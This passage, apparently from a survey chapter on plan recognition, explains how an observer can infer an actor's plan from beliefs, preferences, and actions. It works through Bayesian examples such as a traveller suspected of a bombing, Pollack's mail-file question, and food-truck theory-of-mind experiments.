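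Pynadath and Wellman set the probabilities by hand, drawing partly on the driving model from a project to build an automated taxi. They don't compare the results with real drivers' behavior, so the figures illustrate how context can change a conclusion but don't measure the model's accuracy in real traffic. Multiplying the odds by 2.1 was enough to change the conclusion largely because the probabilities of a pass and a shift were already fairly close.

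Context can improve predictions even before the actor does anything. In Goldman and colleagues' space station model, an operator always wants more electrical power when a spacewalk is coming up. When an observer learns about a spacewalk, the probability that the operator will begin by opening access panel 1 rises from 0.29 to 0.39. For panel 2, which is useful only for saving power, the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.29.

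### Jack's membership and the danger of counting it three times

Even strong evidence about an agent's mind can leave the most probable plan unchanged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are 10 million to 1 that Jack is planning a trip rather than a bombing. He packs a bag and goes to the airport, but these actions don't change the odds because they fit both plans equally well. The observer then learns that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation. If half of bombers belong to one and only 1 in 100,000 ordinary travellers does, membership is 50,000 times as common among bombers. Dividing 10 million by 50,000 leaves odds of 200 to 1 in favour of a trip.

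The probability of a bombing has risen from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 200. An airport guard would have good reason to search the bag, given the harm a mistake could cause, even though it probably contains clothes rather than a bomb.

Jack's membership bears on his beliefs, preferences and capabilities all at once. An observer who scored the three separately might multiply the odds by 50,000 three times and conclude that a bombing was 12.5 million times as likely as a trip. This much more alarming answer would come entirely from counting one fact three times.

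The formula avoids this if $m$ stands for the whole mental state. Membership then affects the calculation only once, through $P(m \mid e)$, by making some combinations of beliefs, preferences and capabilities more probable than others.

Two different facts can overlap in the same way. Imagine that 1 in 10,000 travellers has trained with explosives, and that 8 in 10 bombers have. On its own, learning that Jack had this training would multiply the odds of a bombing by 8,000. But perhaps 30% of the group's members have had the training even when they are only going on holiday, compared with 90% of the members who are planning a bombing. For someone the observer already knows to be a member, the training then multiplies the odds by just 3, leaving 67 to 1 for a trip. Using the figure of 8,000 would give 40 to 1 for a bombing. Each new fact has to be judged in the light of the facts already counted:

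$$\frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid \pi_1)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid \pi_2)} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid \pi_1)}{P(e_1 \mid \pi_2)} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \pi_1)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \pi_2)}$$

An observer may also be tempted to count past behaviour twice. A car's speed is evidence of how fast its driver likes to go, and Pynadath and Wellman suggest including past observations of that speed in the prior for the driver's target speed. An observer who does this shouldn't use the same readings again as evidence from actions.

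### Facts that may have nothing to do with the plan

Some facts about an actor's surroundings reveal very little about the actor's plan, even though they look relevant. A neighbour would need a ladder to paint the house, but a ladder in the garage could easily be there for reasons unrelated to any plan.

Charniak and Goldman calculate how much an object like this should raise the probability of a plan. Let $r$ be the probability that an arbitrary object is a ladder, and $E$ the probability, before looking, that a given object is the one the plan will use. When both are small and the plan is rare, finding that the object is a ladder multiplies the probability of the plan by roughly $1 + E/r$. If $r$ is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 1.1 when $E$ is 1 in 10,000, 2 when $E$ is also 1 in 1,000, and 21 when $E$ is 1 in 50.

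Charniak and Goldman expect $E$ to be low in everyday life. It rises when the observer looks at fewer objects, all from the same place and time, because each is then more likely to be part of what is happening there. Seeing the neighbour carry the ladder outside is much better evidence than seeing it in the garage, where it could have been for years, because people usually have a reason for what they do.

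### How explanations compete

Once an observer has one good explanation for an action, other explanations become less necessary. Wellman and Henrion (1993) analyse this pattern in general terms in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. Goldman and colleagues give a small example in which two plans begin with action *a*. One continues with *b* and the other with *d*, and an actor may be pursuing both at once. After the observer sees *a*, each plan has a probability of 0.67.

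Then the actor does *b*, which only the first plan includes. The first plan is now certain, and the probability of the second falls to 0.33. The figures imply that each plan had a prior of 0.5, so the second should drop back to 0.5 now that the first accounts for *a*. It drops further because an actor pursuing both plans could have done *d* instead of *b* at that point.

If the observer does *b* on the actor's behalf, both probabilities stay at 0.67. The robot can't grind the coffee beans itself and then treat the ground beans as evidence that Alice wanted coffee. But if she is making coffee, the robot can expect her to move on sooner to the step after grinding.

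Wellman and Henrion point out that confirming one cause can instead make another more likely. This matters for mental states because a plan often needs several parts of a mental state together. Suppose Alice will probably take out oranges if she both wants juice and knows how to use the press, but is unlikely to otherwise. If the robot sees her take out oranges and then learns that she wants juice, it should become more confident that she knows how to use the press.

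A simple comparison shows which way the effect goes. For two causes $A$ and $B$ that are independent beforehand, learning $B$ makes $A$ less likely, given the observation $o$, if

$$P(o \mid A, B)\,P(o \mid \text{neither}) < P(o \mid A \text{ only})\,P(o \mid B \text{ only})$$

and more likely if the inequality is reversed. Let Alice take out oranges with probability 0.9 if she wants juice and can use the press, and 0.1 in the other three cases. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.01. If the robot began with even odds on both facts, seeing the oranges makes it 83% sure that she can use the press. Learning that she wants juice raises this to 90%.

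An action may also have no larger plan behind it. Control room operators glance at the temperature when they have nothing else to do. If an observer's model includes temperature checks only as a step in raising the temperature, the observer must conclude from a single glance that the operator is about to turn up the heat. Goldman and colleagues therefore allow for actions that actors do for their own sake. How much the observer can infer from a glance then depends on how often operators look at the gauge out of habit.

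### Actions that haven't happened

The actions an actor has not taken can be as informative as those it has. Once the space station operator has opened the panel and started the generator, only the oxygen plan is unfinished, and its one remaining step is to start the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues calculate what happens as the operator does other things instead.

| Latest action | More power | More oxygen |
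|---|---|---|
| Starts the generator | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Checks the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raises the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The probabilities in each row don't have to add up to 1, since the operator may want both. The last two actions don't involve power or oxygen, but they count as evidence because the operator could have started the oxygen generator at those moments and didn't.

To capture this, the model keeps a list of pending actions, which are the actions in the actor's plans that the actor can now take. At each step the actor picks one at random. If using the oxygen generator were one of two pending actions, the chance of the operator passing over it would be one half at one step and one quarter at two in a row. An operator who doesn't want oxygen will pass over it every time. Earlier systems could leave an action out of the record or state that it would never happen, but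 they couldn't state that it hadn't happened yet.

In the combination formula, $o$ therefore has to cover everything that happened while the observer was watching, including the delays. The inference also depends on how likely the observer was to notice the action. If the observer notices only 8 in 10 actions, and an action had an even chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that the observer doesn't see it. Not seeing it is then weaker evidence than it would be if the observer noticed every action.

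How long the observer should wait before drawing a conclusion depends on the model of delay. If the next action is picked at random from those pending, one that has been pending for an hour is no more likely to come next than one that has just become possible. Goldman and colleagues suggest that an action's chance of being next could instead rise the longer it waits, in which case a long delay would be stronger evidence that the actor never intended it. But under that model, someone who has gone to look for a spare part would seem to have abandoned the plan.

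### When the plan does not settle the actions

The formula uses $P(o \mid \pi)$, which does not include $m$. This matches Pynadath and Wellman's requirement that, given the plan, the actions be independent of the actor's mental state and of the world in which it made the plan. The requirement is reasonable if the plan specifies every step, but less so if the plan is just "make coffee", because Alice's skill and her beliefs about where things are will affect what she does next.

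For example, suppose 70% of drivers signal before moving left, and hardly anyone signals while staying in lane. Seeing no signal then cuts the odds that a driver will move left to about 30% of what they were. But if the observer has watched this driver change lanes many times without ever signalling, the missing signal is almost no evidence about the driver's plan, because this driver's habit is not to signal, whatever the plan.

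Pynadath and Wellman handle part of this problem with a link between the signals for the two halves of a pass. Someone who fails to signal on the way out is unlikely to signal on the way back, so the network doesn't treat the two missing signals as independent evidence. More generally, an observer can keep the mental state in the likelihood:

$$P(\pi \mid o, e) \propto \sum_m P(o \mid \pi, m)\,P(\pi \mid m)\,P(m \mid e)$$

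This is correct in more situations, but the observer now has to know how people with different mental states carry out the same plan. (Habits like signalling are not strictly beliefs, preferences or capabilities, so $m$ would have to include them too.) Another solution is to describe plans in more detail. For example, "pass on the left, or wait if there is no gap" can be a single plan that covers both cases. This makes the list of possible plans longer, and it still won't cover an actor who abandons the plan halfway through and makes a new one.

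The other assumption, that outside evidence affects the plan only through the mental state, fails when $m$ omits part of the mental state that affects the plan. If the observer describes Alice only by her taste in drinks and her beliefs about oranges, the time of day still helps predict her plan, because she may be in a hurry. The observer can fix this by adding to $m$ whatever the hurry changes, such as how much she minds spending time on the press.

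The probabilities are often uncertain also. Huber and colleagues list several sources for them: the observer's own judgment, counts of how often an action appears in the plans for a goal, records of what actors do in practice, and equal probabilities when nothing else is available.

Adding observations also makes the network bigger. In *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000), Pynadath and Wellman warn that the network would eventually grow too large for practical calculation.

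### Methods that do not use Bayes' rule

Many researchers treat plan recognition as abduction, or reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. O'Rorke (1990), in *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction*, traces abduction to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Bayesian plan recognition is one form of abduction, and the others differ in how they choose between explanations.

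Konolige and Pollack (1989), in *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, use defeasible arguments, which further information can defeat. An observer might argue that Alice intends to make juice because she has taken a glass and people take glasses to drink juice. A counterargument would be that she thinks there are no oranges. The observer can then state why one argument should prevail over the other. The observer can also attribute a plan that would fail, whereas earlier formal methods had to assume that the actor's plan was correct according to the observer's own beliefs.

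Arguments are easier to check than a table of probabilities and don't require invented figures. Their weakness in cases like Jack's is that they don't express how much each consideration weighs, and the odds of 200 to 1 depend on those weights. "He belongs to a terrorist group" is more specific than "most people at airports are taking a trip", so an observer who preferred the more specific argument would conclude that Jack was a bomber.

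Weighted abduction gives each assumption a numerical cost. Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) developed it in *Interpretation As Abduction* for understanding texts. The program looks for the lowest-cost explanation of why a text would be true, making assumptions where it has to and merging those that turn out to be the same. An observer can apply the same method to actions by assigning a cost to each assumption about what the actor wants or believes and choosing the explanation with the lowest total.

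If the assumptions are independent and each has a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, the explanation with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable. With base-10 logarithms and the earlier figures for the gun and the bank, the penalty is 1.7 for hunting and 1.3 for cashing a check. Their total of 3 is much lower than the penalty of 6 for a robbery, even though the robbery takes only one assumption.

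The method can still choose a different plan from the Bayesian formula, because it picks the single most probable explanation, while the formula adds up the probabilities of all the mental states that lead to the same plan. Suppose one mental state with probability 0.3 leads to plan A, and seven others with probability 0.1 each lead to plan B. The method chooses plan A, although plan B has a total probability of 0.7 and is more than twice as likely.

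Carberry (1990), who was designing a system to advise people in conversation, objected that full probability calculations would be slow and very hard to justify to an ordinary user. Even the most probable plan is sometimes wrong, and she thought users would forgive a mistake more readily if the system could explain it. She used Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an observer assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among its members. The plausibility of a goal is the total weight of all the sets that include it, so several goals can be fully plausible at once.

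In one of her examples, a student called Al asks about a course in electrical engineering and then one in computer science. The system has to work out his major.

| Evidence | Electrical engineering | Computer science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering course | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Computing course | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

To combine the evidence from the two courses, the system pairs each set from one course with each set from the other, multiplies their weights, and assigns the product to whatever the two sets share. For example, the engineering course puts 0.80 on "engineering or computing" and the computing course puts 0.95 on "computing or mathematics", so 0.76 goes to computing. The system discards the products for pairs with nothing in common, which total about 0.14, and scales up the rest.

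Carberry's system accepts a goal if its plausibility is above 0.9 and no rival comes within 0.7 of it. The evidence from either course alone doesn't meet that standard, but the evidence from both does, so the system concludes that Al is majoring in computer science. A Bayesian observer who started with equal priors and used the plausibilities in the first two rows as likelihoods would also favour computer science over each of the others by 17 to 1. The main difference in this case is that Carberry's system waits when the evidence is thin and accepts a goal when it is clearly ahead, with thresholds that depend on how serious a mistake would be.

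She also warns against inferring a plan just because an action is typical of it. Going to the post office is a typical step in registering for the US military draft, but most people at the post office are there for something else. In Bayesian terms, $P(o \mid \pi)$ is high but the plan's prior is low. Her system therefore uses typical actions only to confirm a goal it has already inferred.

The system treats each conclusion it accepts as certain and reasons from there. From Al's major, it infers that he wants a Bachelor of Science degree. If he then asks about the foreign language requirement, which only the Bachelor of Arts has, it infers that he wants that degree instead. Carberry cites psychological research suggesting that people reason similarly. But uncertainty grows with each step. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of being right when the earlier steps are right, the chance that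 all three are right is 73%. The Bayesian formula keeps track of that uncertainty, while a system that treats each step as certain ignores it until something contradicts the result.

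## Beliefs as evidence, including false ones

Early plan recognition programs were built on the assumption that the actor and the observer have the same beliefs about what actions do, so they couldn't represent a plan based on a mistaken belief. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, found the problem in rules like one from an influential system by James Allen. If an actor wants some condition to hold, the rule allows the observer to infer that the actor wants to do an action that requires it. Pollack pointed out that the rule doesn't specify who believes that the action requires the condition. If only the observer believes this, the actor may have no such plan, and if only the actor believes it, the observer needs some way to find that out.

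Her remedy was to treat a plan as a state of mind instead of a recipe. Suppose she thinks her friend Kathy is in hospital and plans to find out how she is by ringing the hospital and asking for her room. If Kathy has already gone home, the call will fail, but Pollack still had a plan. On her analysis, an actor has a plan to achieve an end by doing certain acts if four things are true:

- The actor believes it can do each act.
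- It believes that doing the acts will achieve the end.
- It believes that each act plays a part in this.
- It intends to do the acts, each for the part it plays, as its way of achieving the end.

Any of these beliefs may be false. An observer who attributes a plan to someone also attributes beliefs to them, and can compare those beliefs with her own. She may think the actor can't do one of the acts, which is a question of capability. Or she may think the acts won't have the result the actor expects, in which case Pollack calls the plan ill-formed.

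### One question, several answers

In Pollack's main example, a man wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to set its permissions to "faculty-read only". His plan is obvious from the question, but the most helpful answer depends on which of his beliefs the person answering thinks is false.

| What the answerer thinks | Helpful answer |
|---|---|
| The plan will work | The command for setting the permissions |
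| He can't set that permission | There is no such setting, but a password-protected directory would keep Tom out |
| He doesn't know that Tom is the system manager | The command, and a warning that Tom is the system manager |
| He doesn't know that permissions don't apply to system managers | The command, and a warning that they don't |

The plan fails for the same reason in the last two rows, but the man is missing a different fact in each. To tell the two cases apart, the answerer has to work out why he expects the permissions to keep Tom out. She knows that restricting a file to a group keeps out anyone who is neither in the group nor the system manager. The man may know this too and wrongly think that Tom is neither. Or he may know the rule but not the exception for system managers. If they both know what Tom's job is, the man must be missing the exception.

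If they both know that Tom is a member of the faculty, the answerer can't see why the man would think Tom couldn't read a file that the faculty can read. Pollack calls a question like this incoherent. Her other example is someone who wants to talk to Kathy and asks how to stand on his head, to which a reasonable reply is "Huh?" Calling a hospital that Kathy has left won't reach her either, but the observer can identify that mistake and correct it.

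Pollack built a demonstration system, SPIRIT, that handled only a few key examples, so the case for her analysis rests on the examples themselves. In *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020) extend her analysis from questions to plans in general. They call a plan ill-formed if it would achieve the goal according to the actor's beliefs but not the observer's, and incoherent if it would fail according to both. A woman who carries a cake to the wrong address, thinking the party is there, has an ill-formed plan. If she buys the cake and throws it away, her actions are incoherent as a plan to bring it to the party.

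If the plan is ill-formed, a helpful observer can tell the woman the right address. If it is incoherent, the observer should suspect that her own model of the woman's beliefs is wrong, and perhaps ask the woman what she believes. Shvo and colleagues call such a model adequate if, for the plans that fit the observations, it agrees with the actor's real beliefs about which goals each plan would achieve. They prove that if the model is adequate, a plan the actor expects to achieve its goal, rightly or wrongly, never looks incoherent for that goal.

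### The likelihood of an action in the believed world

Pollack's observer either finds an explanation or doesn't. An observer who uses probabilities can instead ask how likely each action would be if the world were as the actor believes it to be. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write this as

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(b,a')}}$$

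where $Q_g(b,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ by the best plan that begins with action $a$, starting from the situation $b$ that the actor believes it is in. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the believed situation in place of the real one.

Lang's map of nine places shows how much the substitution can matter. B is a dead end, so an actor who starts at A and goes to B seems to be wasting its time. Suppose the goal is E, G, H or I, each equally likely beforehand, and β is 3. The observer then learns that the actor has an old map showing a road from B to I that no longer exists.

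| Goal | Moves needed via B, real roads | Probability of goal after the move to B | Moves needed via B, old map | Probability of goal after the move to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.002 |
| G | 4 | 0.28 | 3 | 0.05 |
| H | 4 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.05 |
| I | 5 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.91 |

Goal I is the farthest of the four goals from B on the real roads, so the move to B counts against it. An actor heading for I would make that move with probability 0.0012. If the actor is relying on the old map, the probability is 0.91, about 750 times as high, and I changes from the least likely goal to by far the most likely. At β = 1, the probability that I is the goal rises less, from 17% to 51%.

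The observer doesn't have to be sure that the actor has the old map. If she gives this a probability of only 10% beforehand, then after the move to B she should be 93% sure of it and 85% sure that the goal is I. The move is evidence for both because it would make little sense without the false belief, and it makes the most sense if the actor also wants to reach I.

### The student and the food trucks

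People make joint inferences of this kind from very little evidence. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed participants an animated student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots. Three food trucks might park there: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

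Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, even though the Mexican truck was not on campus, and that he had set out thinking it was probably behind the building. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese best.

The model that Baker and colleagues propose reaches the same conclusion by inverse planning, which means running a model of planning backwards with Bayes' rule. For a single action $a$, it is

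$$P(b_0, b_1, d, v, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\,P(b_1 \mid v, b_0)\,P(v \mid s)\,P(b_0, d, s)$$

The last factor is the prior over the student's initial beliefs $b_0$, his desires $d$ and the situation $s$. The factor next to it is the probability that he gets the view $v$ in that situation, which depends on what the buildings hide. He then updates his beliefs from $b_0$ to $b_1$ based on the view, and chooses an action based on his new beliefs and his desires.

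In this calculation, a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. Suppose going round the building takes the student 10 units of effort, whichever truck he ends up at. If he would enjoy Mexican food 20 units more than Korean, the walk is worthwhile only if he thinks the Mexican truck is more likely than not to be there. If he would enjoy it 100 units more, a chance of just over 10% is enough. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) gives a similar case, in which Harold crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that a small chance was worth the walk. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

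In the first experiment, 16 participants used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially thought was in the far spot. The 2017 analysis covers 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew the order in which a student preferred three food carts and had to infer where the carts were from the way he searched. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgments and each model's predictions.

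| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model in which the student can't be wrong could not predict what people think he believes, and it predicted their judgments of his desires less well than the full model did. The cue model contains no beliefs or desires and just associates moving towards a spot with particular ratings. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about a mind at all. The desire ratings and the hidden-cart results are better evidence, since the cue model did much worse on both.

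Baker's thesis reports an earlier analysis of 54 finished paths, with correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. In a version where the student never learns from what he sees, the correlations fall to 0.61 and 0.39. The design and number of participants match the first experiment in the 2017 paper, so the two analyses probably use the same data and shouldn't count as independent support. In five scenarios, the student takes a longer route that no belief or desire could explain. These scenarios account for most of the thesis model's worst errors, and the 2017 analysis leaves them out.

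These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The student is a triangle in an animation, so there is no fact about what he believed. The experiments also made one part of the task easy by showing participants exactly what he could and couldn't see.

Baker suggests that people's judgments were more consistent about desires than about beliefs because actions show desires more directly. When someone reaches for a glass, we can see what she wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass.

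### Programs that allow for mistaken actors

Shvo and colleagues tested what happens when a program attributes the wrong belief to someone. In their simulation, a woman who needs help heads for where she last knew a colleague to be, unaware that the colleague has moved. The observer knows about the move. In one condition he also knows that the woman is unaware of it, and in the other he wrongly assumes that she knows. The table gives the share of 20 problems in which he ranked her true destination as most probable.

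| Share of her actions observed | Observer knows about her false belief | Observer assumes she knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 15% |

Watching for longer hardly helped the observer who was wrong about the agent's beliefs. However, the researchers gave the better observer the agent's false belief, so he didn't have to infer it. The test therefore shows only how much worse an observer does when he is wrong about a crucial belief. Shvo and colleagues note that a mistaken observer could do much better or worse elsewhere, depending on whether the facts he has wrong matter to the plan.

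Their program can also recognise goals about beliefs. A guest who hides a cake in a dark bag before a party may want the cake to be there without the host knowing. To recognise this goal, the observer has to represent what the guest thinks the host will believe.

Farrell and Ware (2020), in *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*, take on the harder task of inferring beliefs as well as goals. They borrow a standard from story generation, where characters should act believably but needn't act optimally. An action makes sense for a character if it could begin a sequence of steps that the character believes possible and that would bring about something it wants, with every step necessary. This resembles Lang's ban on useless steps, except that the character's beliefs determine which steps are useless. Their program tries candidate sets of beliefs and intentions. It keeps those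 that explain the largest number of observed actions and, among these, the ones that require the fewest unexplained actions.

The first test used short generated stories about three characters who move between four rooms, trade objects and sometimes lie. Farrell and Ware hid parts of the stories to produce 855 sequences, each with ten candidate explanations. The program never eliminated the true explanation, because it had generated the story, so the test measured how many of the other nine the program could eliminate. It eliminated all nine in 242 cases and none in 22. Even when the program was given the whole story, about two candidates remained on average, partly because a character may act to prepare for later steps that it never gets to take.

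The second test used 33 recordings of people playing a police training game. The player is an officer facing a man with a knife, who will surrender only if the officer backs off and takes cover behind the car. Approaching him or pointing a gun at him makes him want to attack. The game doesn't explain this, so players can easily have false beliefs about it. The program chose among 48 combinations of beliefs and intentions, and Farrell and Ware compared its choices with those of three human raters.

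In one recording, the officer approaches, draws his gun, walks about a little and eventually fires. The program inferred that the player had wanted the man to surrender but hadn't realised that distance and cover would help. The raters agreed. If false beliefs were ruled out, the obvious conclusion would be that the player wanted to kill him.

In 12 recordings, at least two raters agreed on every belief and intention. The program's answers included theirs in 8 of these (67%), compared with about 17% expected from choosing the same number of candidates at random. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, the raters agreed only moderately with one another, and nobody knew what the players had actually believed. The program also did poorly on players who repeated the order to surrender. It was based on the assumption that they had seen the first order work, which made the second look pointless,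 so it often favoured an intention to kill.

### How an observer learns what the actor believes

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) points out that formal accounts in this literature generally take what other people know as an input, without explaining how an observer infers it. Still, the studies suggest several ways to get that information.

The simplest way to infer what an actor believes is to check what they can see. In the food-truck model, the student sees everything in an unobstructed line from where he stands. Baker's thesis also allows for him occasionally failing to notice something in plain view. An observer who tracks someone's position can therefore record what they have had the chance to learn.

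The observer also has to decide what happens to a belief when the world changes. *UserHarness* (2026), a system that helps language models track what users believe, applies explicit rules. A change replaces a person's old belief only if they see it, and a statement affects only those who hear it. If Alice left the kitchen before somebody ate the last orange, these rules predict that she still thinks there is one left. They are too simple for longer absences, because people expect fruit to disappear from a shared kitchen even when they don't see it go.

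Statements can reveal beliefs directly. The man with the mail file revealed most of his plan by asking his question. But a speaker may lie. The characters in Farrell and Ware's stories, for example, can lie about which object they want. How reliable a statement is therefore depends on the speaker's reasons for being honest.

Past behaviour can also be evidence of what someone believes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a program on simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places, some of which they wrongly think are closed. The program compares ten of a pedestrian's ordinary trips with five recent ones. If someone often went to a café but has recently stopped, this suggests they think it has closed.

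The simulated pedestrians have fixed preferences, so a change in their habits can't mean they have grown tired of the coffee, as it might for a real customer. Doering and colleagues trained the program on the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which are available only in a simulation. They don't claim that behaviour alone is enough to identify those beliefs.

An observer with no specific evidence about an actor's beliefs usually assumes that he shares hers. Pollack's answerer attributes her own beliefs to the man unless she has reason to think he disagrees, and Farrell and Ware's characters believe the truth unless the story specifies otherwise. This assumption is sensible for common knowledge, such as the fact that juice comes from oranges, but it works badly when the observer knows much more than the actor. Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, give the example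 of an AI that manages a building and knows the state of every door. The AI would be wrong to assume that someone walking down a corridor knows this too.

Most of an actor's beliefs don't affect the plan, so the observer doesn't need to infer them all. People seem to focus on the ones that do. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 participants watched a player search boxes for keys, then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural they were as descriptions. If the player walks to box 1, "she thinks there is a blue key in box 1" is a better description than "she thinks box 2 is empty", even if the second is almost certainly true.

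The researchers scored each statement on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether the belief would have been enough to produce the action. These causal scores correlated at 0.81 with people's rankings, compared with 0.36 for the probability that the statement was true. The comparison puts the probability measure at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately chose statements that were all plausible.

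### Inventing a belief to save a hypothesis

An observer can defend almost any guess about a plan by inventing a false belief for the actor, just as she could by inventing an extra errand. Persiani and Hellström's method illustrates this risk because it searches for combinations of beliefs and goals that make the actor's behaviour as efficient as possible. If someone walks towards a locked door without first fetching the key, the method infers that they think the door is open. That may be right, but they could also be planning to knock. In Persiani and Hellström's tests, each candidate belief about a fact starts with a probability of one half, so the method does not initially favour ordinary beliefs over strange ones.

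On Lang's map, an imaginary road from B to I explained the move to B and made I the likely goal. But an imaginary road from B to E, G or H would put B on a shortest route to that place instead. Unless the observer has reason to suspect a particular one of these mistakes, the move suggests only that the actor is wrong about something.

As with errands, each invented belief needs a prior based on evidence other than the action it is meant to explain. If 1 actor in 10 has the old map, the move to B makes it 93% likely that this actor has it. If 1 in 100 has it, the probability is 55%, and if 1 in 10,000 has it, about 1%.

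An action that suggests a false belief may also be a random slip. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) assumes that actors sometimes carry out a random action instead of the one they intended. Suppose the traveller takes a random wrong turn 1 time in 20. With a 10% prior on the old map, the move to B then raises the map's probability to only 60%, instead of 93%.

Sometimes the observer is wrong. Pollack's answerer always assumes that her beliefs are complete and correct, which may be reasonable for someone running a help desk. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* considers the opposite case, in which the actor knows what each action does but the observer's knowledge of this is incomplete. If the traveller on Lang's map is local and the observer has never visited, the move to B may be evidence of a new road.

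People take advantage of this when they know someone is better informed. In the treasure hunt that Ying, Truong and colleagues designed, participants could pay to watch another player who knew which wizard held a useful amulet. They watched for an average of 2.9 steps on one map and 7.0 steps on a version with two more wizards, where the other player's early moves were less revealing.

Pollack's own rules show how hard it is to say when an explanation has gone too far. One of them allows the answerer to suppose that the man knows her rule about permissions except for one condition. She uses it to drop the condition about system managers. Read literally, it would also allow her to drop the condition that Tom isn't in the group. Then even the question that Pollack calls incoherent could be explained by supposing that the man thinks "faculty-read only" keeps out the faculty. The answerer should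 reject this explanation because hardly anyone who knows the phrase would believe that, but the rule includes no test of how probable a belief is.

When several explanations remain possible, Farrell and Ware suggest choosing one according to the purpose. An observer might prefer the explanation with the fewest false beliefs. A tutoring program might prefer the one with the most, so that it doesn't skip anything the student needs to learn, and a police trainer might assume an officer had good intentions unless the evidence rules them out. Preferring few false beliefs is a reasonable rough prior, since most everyday beliefs are true. The other two choices help avoid serious mistakes, but they aren't evidence that the student is ignorant or that the officer meant well.

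## Preferences as evidence

Two people with the same map and the same beliefs about it may set off in different directions because they want different things. An observer can describe what they want as goals or as utilities. A goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it can express how much better one outcome is than another.

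*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) argues that goals alone are too crude to explain most choices. Its example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Some ways of getting bananas take longer than others, yield fewer or worse bananas, or end with the monkey slipping on a peel. All of them satisfy the goal, so it gives the monkey no reason to pick one over another. It also gives no guidance if the monkey can't get bananas at all.

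An observer who knows only the goal has the same difficulty. Suppose the monkey can grab a bruised bunch from a low branch or drag a box across the clearing to reach a ripe one. Both plans succeed, so the observer can't tell from the goal which to expect. If she knows that the monkey values the bruised bunch at 2, the ripe bunch at 6 and the effort of dragging the box at −3, she should expect it to fetch the box, because the ripe bunch is worth 3 after the effort and the bruised bunch only 2. If the monkey is tired and the effort counts as −5, she should expect it to settle for the bruised bunch. Lang's cheapest-plan theory avoids the problem by assuming that every actor wants to save moves, which is a claim about preferences.

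Wellman and Doyle don't abandon goals. They define a goal as something that never makes an outcome worse if everything else stays the same. In symbols, $\gamma$ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, w) \succeq (\neg\gamma, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

where $w$ describes everything else about the outcome and $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Goals in this sense rank one plan above another only if it achieves every goal the other achieves and the two leave everything else the same. The monkey's plans differ in effort and in the quality of the fruit, so its goal doesn't rank them.

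The definition also helps observers avoid an easy mistake. Someone who always wears a raincoat in the rain may seem to have the goal of wearing a raincoat, but she would rather not wear one on a dry day. Wellman and Doyle suggest that "I am dry" expresses her preference better. An observer who has watched her only in wet weather will predict her plans correctly with either description while it rains, but the raincoat goal will lead to a wrong prediction on a dry day.

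### Choosing an end and choosing a route to it

Knowledge of an actor's preferences affects the inference in two places. It sets the probability of each end $g$ the actor might pursue, and it ranks the plans for reaching that end:

$$P(\pi \mid m) = \sum_g P(g \mid m)\,P(\pi \mid g, m)$$

Suppose an actor on Lang's map starts at A and is heading for either E or G. It goes first to C. The shortest route to E is ACE, while the shortest route to G is ADG, so the move to C suggests E. But the observer may know that this actor minds the steep road between D and G as much as three ordinary moves. ADG then counts as four moves instead of two, and ACEG, which takes three, becomes the best way to reach G.

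The table gives the probability that the actor is heading for E after the move to C. These probabilities hold if β is 3 and the actor considers only routes without useless steps.

| What the observer knows about ends | No known dislike | Dislikes the road between D and G |
|---|---|---|
| E and G are equally likely | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| The actor goes to G three times as often as to E | 0.87 | 0.27 |

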